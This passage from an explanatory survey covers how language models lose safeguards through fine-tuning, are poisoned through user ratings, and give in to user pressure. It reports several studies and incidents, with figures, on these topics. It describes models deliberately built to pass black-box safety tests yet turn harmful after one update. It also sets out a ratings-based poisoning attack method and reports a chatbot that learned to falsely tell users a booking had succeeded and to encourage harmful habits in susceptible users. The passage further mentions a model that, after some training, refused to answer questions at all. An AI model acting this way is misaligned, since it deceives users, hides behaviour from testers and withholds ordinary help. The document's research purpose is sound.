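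Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, worked worst. It cut the score on the programming task from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent, and the model still gave unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time. The methods that rehearsed safe behaviour or compared the model's responses with the safe model's generally kept it safer and let it learn more.

People who fine-tune an open-weight model themselves could also use these methods. A careful hospital, for example, might use them to make its customised model less likely to lose its safeguards by accident.

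### Passing a test before the next update

Most safety tests examine a model as it is now. A tester sends it requests and checks the answers, without looking at the weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that such tests can't guarantee how the model will behave after even one more training step.

Their theorem applies to any list of forbidden answers to particular questions and any set of training data. Under mild technical conditions, a model can avoid every forbidden answer now and still give one after a single update on that data, even if the data is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers. No test that uses only inputs and outputs can rule this out, even with unlimited questions.

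The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical answers but respond differently to training. For example, two tiny models each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. Both receive the input 1, and training pushes the output toward 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first update lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight.

| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
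|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Model B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

Before the update, the two models give the same output for every possible input, so questioning them cannot tell them apart. The same update then changes one completely and the other barely at all. Bakman and colleagues do something similar with large grids of weights, choosing them so that the update produces a particular forbidden answer. The defence that makes all training slow also changes how a model learns without changing its answers.

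A second theorem shows that the amount of bad behaviour a model can hide in this way may grow in proportion to its number of spare parameters. The researchers tested this by training a model to reveal random sequences only after an update. The number of sequences it could hide rose roughly in proportion to the number of trainable parameters. Manoj and Blum also traced the danger of backdoors to spare capacity.

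To see whether this could happen in real language models, Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile versions of two open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. These were meant to behave well until they were updated on 32 harmless, general-purpose examples. The table gives the results for Llama. The private information was about invented authors. The last column shows the results of an update on maths problems instead of the general-purpose examples.

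| Test | Ordinary model, before and after | Fragile version, before | Fragile version, after | Fragile version, after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5%, 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8%, 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% | 54.9% |
| Private information recovered | 0%, 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Before the update, the fragile version of Mistral looked safer than the original, with 94.8 per cent of its answers safe compared with 85.2 per cent. After the update, only 4.4 per cent of its answers were safe. Most of the hidden behaviour also appeared after updates on other general-purpose examples, but a single update on maths problems had little effect.

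The ordinary models stayed safe after one update, so this result isn't evidence that models normally become fragile. Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether such extreme fragility ever arises without someone training it in. In practice, the fragile language models didn't match the originals exactly, so a thorough enough test might have found a difference. The researchers reply that whoever builds such a model can train it to pass any fixed set of test questions.

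The danger is therefore clearest when a company downloads a model from somebody it has no reason to trust and then fine-tunes it, or uses it in a system that keeps learning after release. Retesting the model after each update would catch many problems. Testers can also try updates before a model's release, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so with harmful fine-tuning. The choice of trial update also matters, since a tester who fine-tuned the fragile Llama only on the maths problems would have passed it.

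## Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls the model's weights, but it may train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anyone with an account can then influence the weights, and the change reaches every user because they all share one model. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model, but that changes only their own copy.

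### From a thumbs-up to a change in the weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it.

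Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe one that Meta built for its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It gives each answer a score *r*, and learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers so that

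$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A rater has a 73 per cent chance of choosing an answer that leads by 1 point and a 95 per cent chance of choosing one that leads by 3 points.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, with no second answer to compare, so Meta trained separate reward models to predict how likely users were to give a thumbs-up. Another method, KTO, needs no reward model. It raises the probability of answers that received a thumbs-up and lowers the probability of those that received a thumbs-down, measured against an earlier copy of the model.

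Users' ratings cost the company nothing, unlike those of paid annotators. They give an outsider less control over the model than a planted web page does. A user chooses the question but can't write the answer, so a rating can only strengthen or weaken an answer the model has already produced.

### Tay, and what nobody outside Microsoft knows about it

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that people could talk to on Twitter and two messaging apps. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day Tay was praising Hitler and posting hatred of feminists. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

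Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It said it had built filters and tested Tay with small groups of users. The Next Web (2016) pointed out that Microsoft didn't explain what the vulnerability was.

Tay picked up new language from the people it talked to, but how much of its abuse came from this is unknown, so it is unclear how far Tay was a case of poisoning. CNN reported that Tay would repeat anything a user wrote after "repeat after me", an existing feature that users could exploit without Tay learning anything. Other users got Tay to agree with hateful statements, which might also have left no lasting change. Tay also posted "i love feminism now", which might better fit a program that echoed whoever was talking to it than one that had learned a settled view. A Washington Post journalist suspected that Microsoft's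 staff had edited some of the replies.

### Planting a lesson with 200 ratings

A controlled experiment provides better evidence. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and ratings. The attacker wrote prompts that led the model to produce a chosen false statement some of the time and a harmless alternative the rest of the time, then rated the false statement up and the alternative down. The model has to produce the false statement at least sometimes, or the attacker has nothing to reward.

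The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 ratings came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The researchers then questioned the retrained model without the attacker's prompts.

One false lesson was about an invented African animal called a wag. Given a choice between a true and a false statement about it, the model chose the false one 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on the form of the attack. For false financial news, such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index, the figure rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent. The attacker also trained the model to write insecure code, and 60 per cent of its programs for fetching data from a website skipped the check that the site was genuine. The model's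 scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. As in Souly and colleagues' work on pretraining, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings concern other subjects, so they change the model's weights in unrelated directions and don't cancel the effect of the false ones.

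Planted facts appeared much less often when the model answered freely than when it chose between two statements. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, they appeared in only 16 per cent of free answers. The programming habit was probably easier to plant because the model already knew both ways of writing the code, and the ratings only had to change which one it preferred. The attack was also weaker under DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of answers, where the paper puts its effect on multiple-choice questions at 11 per cent.

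The experiment assumes that the company retrains its model on users' ratings without filtering them. It used simulated records, not a running service, and the attacker's share never fell below about 1 per cent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a thousand of them rated a single answer in a week, 200 false ratings would make up 0.04 per cent of that week's ratings. The pretraining results suggest that an attack might still work with such a small share, but nobody has shown this for ratings.

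### Users who like the wrong answers

Ratings can also teach a model harmful behaviour when nobody is attacking it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from other language models that played the users.

In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking software returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot told them the booking had succeeded. In another task, modelled on therapy, users wanted approval for habits such as heavy drinking or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage those habits.

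Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2 per cent. The model still learned to encourage harmful habits, but only in conversations with those users. It recognised them from profiles that described them as, for example, easily convinced. The pattern also appeared when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

Training would produce this because it gets more approvals. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of harmful advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, while one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the advice it approves of gets 100. The same ability to adapt to each user that makes a chatbot more useful also lets it get the last two approvals.

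Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor triggered by the user's profile, although nobody planted it. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The remedies they tried were disappointing. Mixing in safety examples, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped claiming success and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

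The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment can't show how common such users are in practice. It does show that a model can learn to give bad answers even when few users reward them. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, so the problem wasn't limited to Llama.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder version of this problem reached real users in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

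OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account on 2 May said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

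In an example with invented scores, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give either of two answers.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total with ratings weighted at 10% | Total with ratings weighted at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Training starts to favour flattery once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights it used. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, so they were probably one cause among several.

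OpenAI tested the update before launch but had no specific test for flattery. A trial with a small group of users went well, which is unsurprising because it partly measured the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

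OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the numerical results looked good. It would add tests for flattery, pay more attention to expert testers and let volunteers try some updates early. It also planned to let users choose between personalities and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, but it did not say that it would stop learning from ratings.

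### What a company would lose by ignoring its users

Refusing to learn from users would prevent false ratings from changing the model, but it would also discard useful corrections. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much information those corrections contain. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised answers from 1,000 real conversations in which a user had commented on a problem with the answer, once with the comment and once without it. The models also revised, in the same way, 2,000 faulty answers made by inserting four different kinds of error, one at a time, into each of 500 good answers. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

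| Conversations and model | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Real, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Inserted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |

These comments contain much more information than a thumbs-down. In a smaller test, the researchers told the models only that the answer was wrong, which is closer to a thumbs-down. This still raised the share of fixed errors by 3.4 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one.

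Having a stronger AI model judge the answers might be safer, but it may not give a company the same information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on real conversations in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision in 34 per cent of cases for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. It often chose the uncorrected answer, apparently because it favoured improvements in style.

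This may explain an earlier, more negative result. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) argued in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that user feedback is a noisy signal for training. They used a reward model to compare revised answers, and it scored those written without the feedback higher. If reward models share the AI judge's blind spot, that comparison undervalued the feedback. Their warning about noise still matters, though, because they also found a real user who praised a model for answers it should have refused to give.

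The newer study has limits too. It tested whether comments help a model revise an answer, not whether training on them improves the model. On real conversations, human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring. The researchers used another model to select comments that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9 per cent passed. A request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, for example, is useful feedback but shouldn't change the recipe for everyone.

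### Limits, agreement and expert checks

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from one account can enter the training data. With a limit of five, the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' standard test would need 40 accounts instead of one. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works against someone willing to open that many accounts. The limit would also discard reports from honest people who use the chatbot heavily and find many errors.

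If a company could identify dishonest users, it could remove all their ratings. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) estimated how much this could help a program that learns to recognise unsafe messages. When half of the people labelling its examples were trolls, its error rate was 31 per cent. Removing the trolls' data cut this to 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when everyone was honest. The remaining difference comes from having less data. The 8 per cent figure is for a developer who knows exactly who the trolls are.

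A company could instead act on a rating only when several independent users agree. Like taking the median of five sources, this protects against a lone attacker but fails when most of the sources are wrong. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, argue that no method of combining ratings can solve this. If eight raters prefer one answer and two prefer another, the ratings look the same whether the eight or the two are right, so a system needs some outside information to tell which.

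One proposed defence is to check a random sample of interactions against the truth and learn which raters to trust on which subjects. In a simulation with ten raters, two were always honest, three lied in some situations, and five approved of everything. Taking the median of the ratings worked worse than using no defence. Checking about one interaction in 20 was enough for the system to learn the right choices, but the method failed when fewer than about one in 100 were checked.

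They also show that trusting biased raters can do more harm than distrusting honest ones. A system that trusts biased raters can keep making the same error however much data it collects. Distrusting honest raters slows learning, and if the system ignores half of the honest ratings, the limit on its total losses rises by a factor of about 1.4. This favours caution about which raters to trust, provided that attackers can't corrupt the checks themselves.

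Expert ratings are one way to make such checks. Meta uses trained annotators for its main reward signal and gives users' reactions only a supporting role, because those reactions remain noisy even after filtering. Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of annotators. The model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It may still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

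Comparing different sources of ratings can also reveal problems. Meta tracks separate reward scores for its chatbot's conversations with internal testers and with users. The twelfth version beat the previous one 70.7 per cent of the time on the score for users' conversations, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on the score for internal ones. In a live trial, it reduced the depth of users' engagement by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65 per cent, as a warning. The comparison caught a model that had been trained too hard on one signal, but an attacker who changed the model's answers on a single subject would hardly affect either average.

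Requiring agreement may bring little benefit when the raters are honest. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers and trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed. That model predicted unanimous judgements correctly 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 71.0 per cent for a reward model trained on one randomly chosen annotator's opinion of every pair.

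Agreement rules can also discount feedback from people whose needs differ from the majority's. Meta's chatbot sometimes answered in English when people wrote to it in Hindi, a fault that most users would never encounter. Its reward model had the same bias, so more training on that model's scores could have made the problem worse. Meta found the fault in users' conversations and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a set of difficult test cases, the failure rate fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

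## Language models that accept correction in conversation

A chatbot also learns from its users without changing its weights, through in-context learning. When someone writes "I don't think that's right", the objection becomes part of the model's input and may change its next answer. Unlike a false rating, a false claim in a conversation normally affects only that conversation, but it can still lead the chatbot to give the user a wrong answer.

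Ideally, a model would drop a wrong answer when someone shows it good evidence and keep a right one when someone merely insists it is wrong. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user's unsupported claim. A model that never changed its answers would avoid sycophancy, but nobody could correct it, so a useful test has to measure both whether a model accepts good corrections and whether it resists unsupported claims.

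### How much an objection is worth

*BASIL* (2025) measures language models against Bayes' rule, which determines how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of an answer, so the odds that the answer is wrong are 1 to 9. If users object to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones, an objection is four times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it multiplies the odds of error by four.

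| What has happened | Odds of error | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One objection | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent objections | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent objections | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Three objections from the same person | 4 to 9 | 31% |

In the last row, someone who has objected once will keep objecting whether or not the answer is wrong, so the repeated objections add no information. After one objection, the model should sound less sure but keep its answer.

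A less confident model should react differently to the same objection. If it starts out 60 per cent sure, one objection raises the chance that its answer is wrong from 40 to 73 per cent. With these users, a single objection makes an answer probably wrong whenever the model was less than 80 per cent sure of it.

Dishonest users make honest objections less valuable, because a model that can't tell honest users from dishonest ones has to give less weight to every objection. If honest users objected to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones, and the other half of users objected to everything, users as a group would object to 90 per cent of wrong answers and 60 per cent of right ones. For an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, one objection would then raise that chance to only 14 per cent, and three independent objections would raise it to 27 per cent.

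*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) points out that the model doesn't know these percentages in a real conversation. The paper treats Bayes' rule as a way to judge whether a change of mind was justified, and doesn't assume that models follow it.

### Training to resist, to accept, or both

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) gave an early and clear measurement of both abilities. The researchers had two small models argue about trivia questions and recorded several possible replies at each turn, so every discussion branched like a tree. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for every correct answer further down its branch. The researchers then used DPO to train models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

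They trained one version of each model only on examples of resisting a wrong argument, a second only on examples of accepting a right one, and a third on an equal mix. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of cases in which the model kept a right answer against a wrong argument, and the second is the share in which it gave up a wrong answer for a right one.

| Model | Before training | Resist only | Accept only | Balanced |
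|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5%, 61.5% | 50.7%, 13.7% | 41.7%, 66.2% | 80.4%, 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1%, 59.2% | 54.7%, 19.4% | 27.6%, 57.4% | 61.7%, 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.3%, 65.6% | 64.7%, 22.4% | 20.9%, 62.6% | 53.0%, 59.2% |

Training only to resist ruined all three models' ability to accept a correct argument. It also didn't make the largest model more resistant on average, because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Training only to accept raised acceptance in the largest model but not in the two smaller ones.

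Balanced training increased both resistance and acceptance in the two Llama models, although the 8B model's acceptance rose by only one point. Mistral became much more resistant but lost about six points of acceptance. These results are still hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off, since the largest model gained 26 points of resistance and 7 of acceptance from the same training.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether the balanced 8B model switched answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other speaker's were enough to predict its choice 96 per cent of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare how plausible the two answers were, which is sensible for trivia covered in its training data. This would probably work less well for corrections about later events, because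 a surprising truth would look as implausible as a lie.

Balance was harder to achieve in later work. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on four sets of questions. They measured how often a model gave up a right answer because the user disagreed, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. On a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure cut the rate of abandoned right answers by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the rate of corrected wrong answers by 54 points. On questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training improved both rates.

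Ma and colleagues also trained models on the two goals together, but this failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Three of these failures involved Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well and so had less to gain.

### Medical knowledge and firmness

Stronger pressure can overturn answers that a model clearly knows. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, built a test called MED-STRESS from 800 medical questions and used it on nine models from 2024 and 2025. After each model answered, the tester challenged it for three rounds in one of four ways:

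- Asking repeatedly whether it was sure.
- Posing as a senior doctor and then as the hospital's chief of medicine, who finally threatened to report the model for incompetence.
- Claiming that the patient's symptoms contradicted the answer.
- Warning that the patient could die if the model was wrong.

None of the challenges included new medical evidence. The table shows how many first answers were right and how many of those were still right after the third round.

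| Model | Right at first | Still right after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 93.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 78.8% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 1.6% |

Knowing more medicine didn't reliably make a model firmer. GPT-4o knew the most and kept fewer than half of its right answers, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B kept four-fifths. HuatuoGPT, which its developers had trained specifically for medicine, kept almost none. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did well on both measures, so knowledge and firmness can go together. (The comparison of knowledge slightly favours GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, because the researchers chose questions that all three had answered correctly in an earlier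 run.)

Pretending to be the chief of medicine worked best: GPT-4o gave up 96 per cent of its right answers, compared with 16 per cent when the tester only asked whether it was sure. Some loss of confidence would be reasonable if a senior doctor disagreed in a hospital, because the disagreement would be real evidence. But anybody can claim to be a senior doctor in a chat window, and if a model trusts that claim, any user can easily overrule the model.

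Instructing a model to change its diagnosis only when it received new clinical facts helped a lot. With this instruction, GPT-4o kept 92.8 per cent of its right answers and Claude Sonnet 4 kept 96.6 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B rose only to 8 per cent.

### Does the overall score favour firmness?

Xiao and colleagues also compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B. Their own method, R-FT, fine-tunes Llama on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as DeepSeek-R1 defends correct answers through every round of pressure. The other two are Stengel-Eskin's balanced training and DuET-PD, a 2025 method that also aims at both resistance and acceptance. For this comparison, the researchers added a test in which the model received valid evidence against its wrong answers. The last column of the table is a recalculation that gives firmness and correction equal weight.

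| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Published overall score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% | 35.7% | 55% |
| Balanced training | 61.4% | 78.4% | 68.4% | 70% |
| R-FT | 99.8% | 59.7% | 90.0% | 80% |

The paper doesn't give a formula for the overall score, but counting every question once almost reproduces it, giving 33, 66 and 91 per cent. The trained models answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly at first, so firmness gets about three-quarters of the weight in such a score. If firmness and acceptance of correction are weighted equally, R-FT still scores highest, but its lead over balanced training shrinks from 22 points to 10.

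R-FT ranks first when firmness makes up at least a third of the score, and DuET-PD ranks first when it makes up less than 28 per cent. Balanced training ranks first only between those two weights.

The right weight for firmness depends on how often the model is wrong and on who objects. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the users in the worked example object to 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones out of every 100. About 69 per cent of their objections concern right answers, so firmness should count for 69 per cent, and R-FT would be the best choice. If the model is right only half the time, they object to 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Firmness should then count for 20 per cent, which makes DuET-PD the best choice. Training a model to be firm makes sense if it is usually right, but would make a weak model stick to its mistakes.

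R-FT's drawback is serious in medicine, since the trained model kept 40 per cent of its wrong answers even when given valid evidence against them. The paper doesn't report a correction rate for the model before training, so it's unclear how much of this resistance to correction R-FT caused.

### Confidence and sensitivity

A model may keep a right answer because it was very confident in it or because pressure has little effect on it. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the two separately. They define a model's truth margin as

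$$S_0 = \log P(\text{true answer}) - \log P(\text{false answer})$$

Pressure towards the false answer lowers the margin by an amount called the push. The model changes its answer when the push is larger than the initial margin.

The worked example fits this description if the model has only two answers to choose from. A model that is 90 per cent sure has a margin of log 9, or 2.2. One objection pushes the margin down by log 4, or 1.4, to 0.8, which leaves the model 69 per cent sure. Three independent objections push it down by 4.2, which is enough to change the answer.

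Confidence that better matches what a model knows helps to explain how resistance and openness to correction can improve together. For example, two models might both react to an objection by multiplying their estimated odds of error by four. One is 75 per cent sure of everything it says, so a single objection makes it drop every answer, right or wrong. The other is 95 per cent sure when it is right and 60 per cent sure when it is wrong. After one objection, it estimates a 17 per cent chance of error for its right answers and 73 per cent for its wrong ones, so it keeps the right answers and drops the wrong ones.

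De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They added different kinds of pressure to questions the models could answer:

| Pressure towards a false answer | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| A user who is very unsure | 17% |
| A majority opinion | 21% |
| An offer of money | 33% |
| A random person's testimonial | 46% |
| A user who is very sure | 47% |
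| An expert | 55% |

Telling the model who the user was, without endorsing any answer, changed fewer than 1 per cent of answers. The models were reacting to the user's claim about the answer, and the wording of that claim determined how strongly they reacted.

Instruction tuning after pretraining reduced the average share of changed answers from 23.3 to 16.3 per cent, almost entirely by raising the truth margin. Sensitivity, measured relative to the spread of each model's margins, showed no clear change. The instruction-tuned version changed fewer answers in 17 of 23 pairs of models, and most of the exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Larger instruction-tuned models tended to have both higher margins and lower sensitivity than smaller ones.

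But the study used only questions that the models got right without pressure, and extra confidence would protect a wrong answer just as well as a right one. Accepting correction depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) provides some evidence that models are. It found that they gave in more often when their original answer was wrong, and that reasoning before answering mainly protected the right answers.

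De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident might shrink the margin that protects its right answers, without visibly changing its accuracy. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models to state how confident they were during an argument. This made the models give in sooner, although the researchers had thought it might help them resist.

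### Room to reconsider

An objection that carries no information can also help if it gets the model to check its work. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer, right or wrong, with the same expression of doubt. The models could then write a reply before giving a final answer. The table shows results for general knowledge questions.

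| Model | Longest reply allowed | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With more room, both models corrected many more of their mistakes. The 8B model dropped about as many right answers as before, and the 4B model dropped somewhat more. Lee gives a simple rule for when doubting a model's answers improves them. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers it drops, accuracy changes by

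$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

This is positive when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), so a model that starts out more accurate is more likely to lose accuracy when its answers are doubted. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is 76 per cent, and 66 per cent of its first answers were right. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6 per cent on a set of science questions, above its threshold of 74.2, and its measured accuracy fell slightly.

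Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B firmer by directly changing its internal activity, in a version of the test that allowed no written reply. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but the share of mistakes it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Other measurements suggested that abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones share an internal signal when the reply is cut short, but not when the model can finish its reasoning. Some of the apparent conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction may therefore come from tests that don't let models reason fully.

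The gain in accuracy may have come more from the chance to reason than from the objection itself. In the first round the models had to choose an answer immediately, without writing any reasoning, so the objection gave them their first chance to work the problem out. A model that reasons before its first answer might gain less.

### Tests of current models

Tests of newer models still show a link between giving in to users and accepting better evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was right and the prompt suggested a wrong one. In the other half, the first answer was wrong and the prompt suggested the right one. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source the prompt described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook.

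| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 adopted only 27 per cent of the source's suggestions. Half of the suggestions were correct, so it accepted at most 54 per cent of the correct ones. Counting only how often a model gives in to users makes Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, because it leaves out the correct suggestions that Opus 5 rejected. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of the source's suggestions, including nearly all the wrong ones. This is partly defensible because the model had been told the source was reliable, but it would be dangerous if an attacker had written that description.

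Instructing models to defer less to users didn't solve the problem. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, and this decline was closely correlated with the decline in deference to users.

Flattery, which models can learn from training on users' approval, doesn't seem to fully explain these results. When Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false claim influenced their answers about as much as before. The models seemed to treat the claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

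Some current models resist pressure well. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) had models tutor a student who presented correct work on engineering problems and insisted that it was wrong. On problems that each model could solve on its own, Gemini 4 Argon wrongly rejected the student's work in 1.6 per cent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5 per cent, and three open-weight models in 20 to 50 per cent. These figures don't measure whether a model accepts valid corrections, so a tutor that never changed its mind would score perfectly.

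Testing whether models accept warranted corrections requires deciding what counts as good evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) gives models a question together with a user's unsupported claim, a passage of text, or both. The claim and the passage support different answers, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. The passages are deliberately false so that the model can't already know the answer they support. The paper counts following the passage as successful updating, but the same behaviour would be a failure if a stranger had planted the passage, perhaps with hidden instructions in it. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which tested sixty models, acknowledges that giving in to a user can be reasonable and that its researchers decided which positions a model ought to keep.

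Averages can also hide changes unrelated to evidence. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of made-up words in front of test questions. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four tests. On a set of difficult science questions, though, its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.9 points after a correction for chance, and by the same measure it fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. Gains on some questions had offset losses on others. A study of persuasion that reports only average accuracy could miss such changes.

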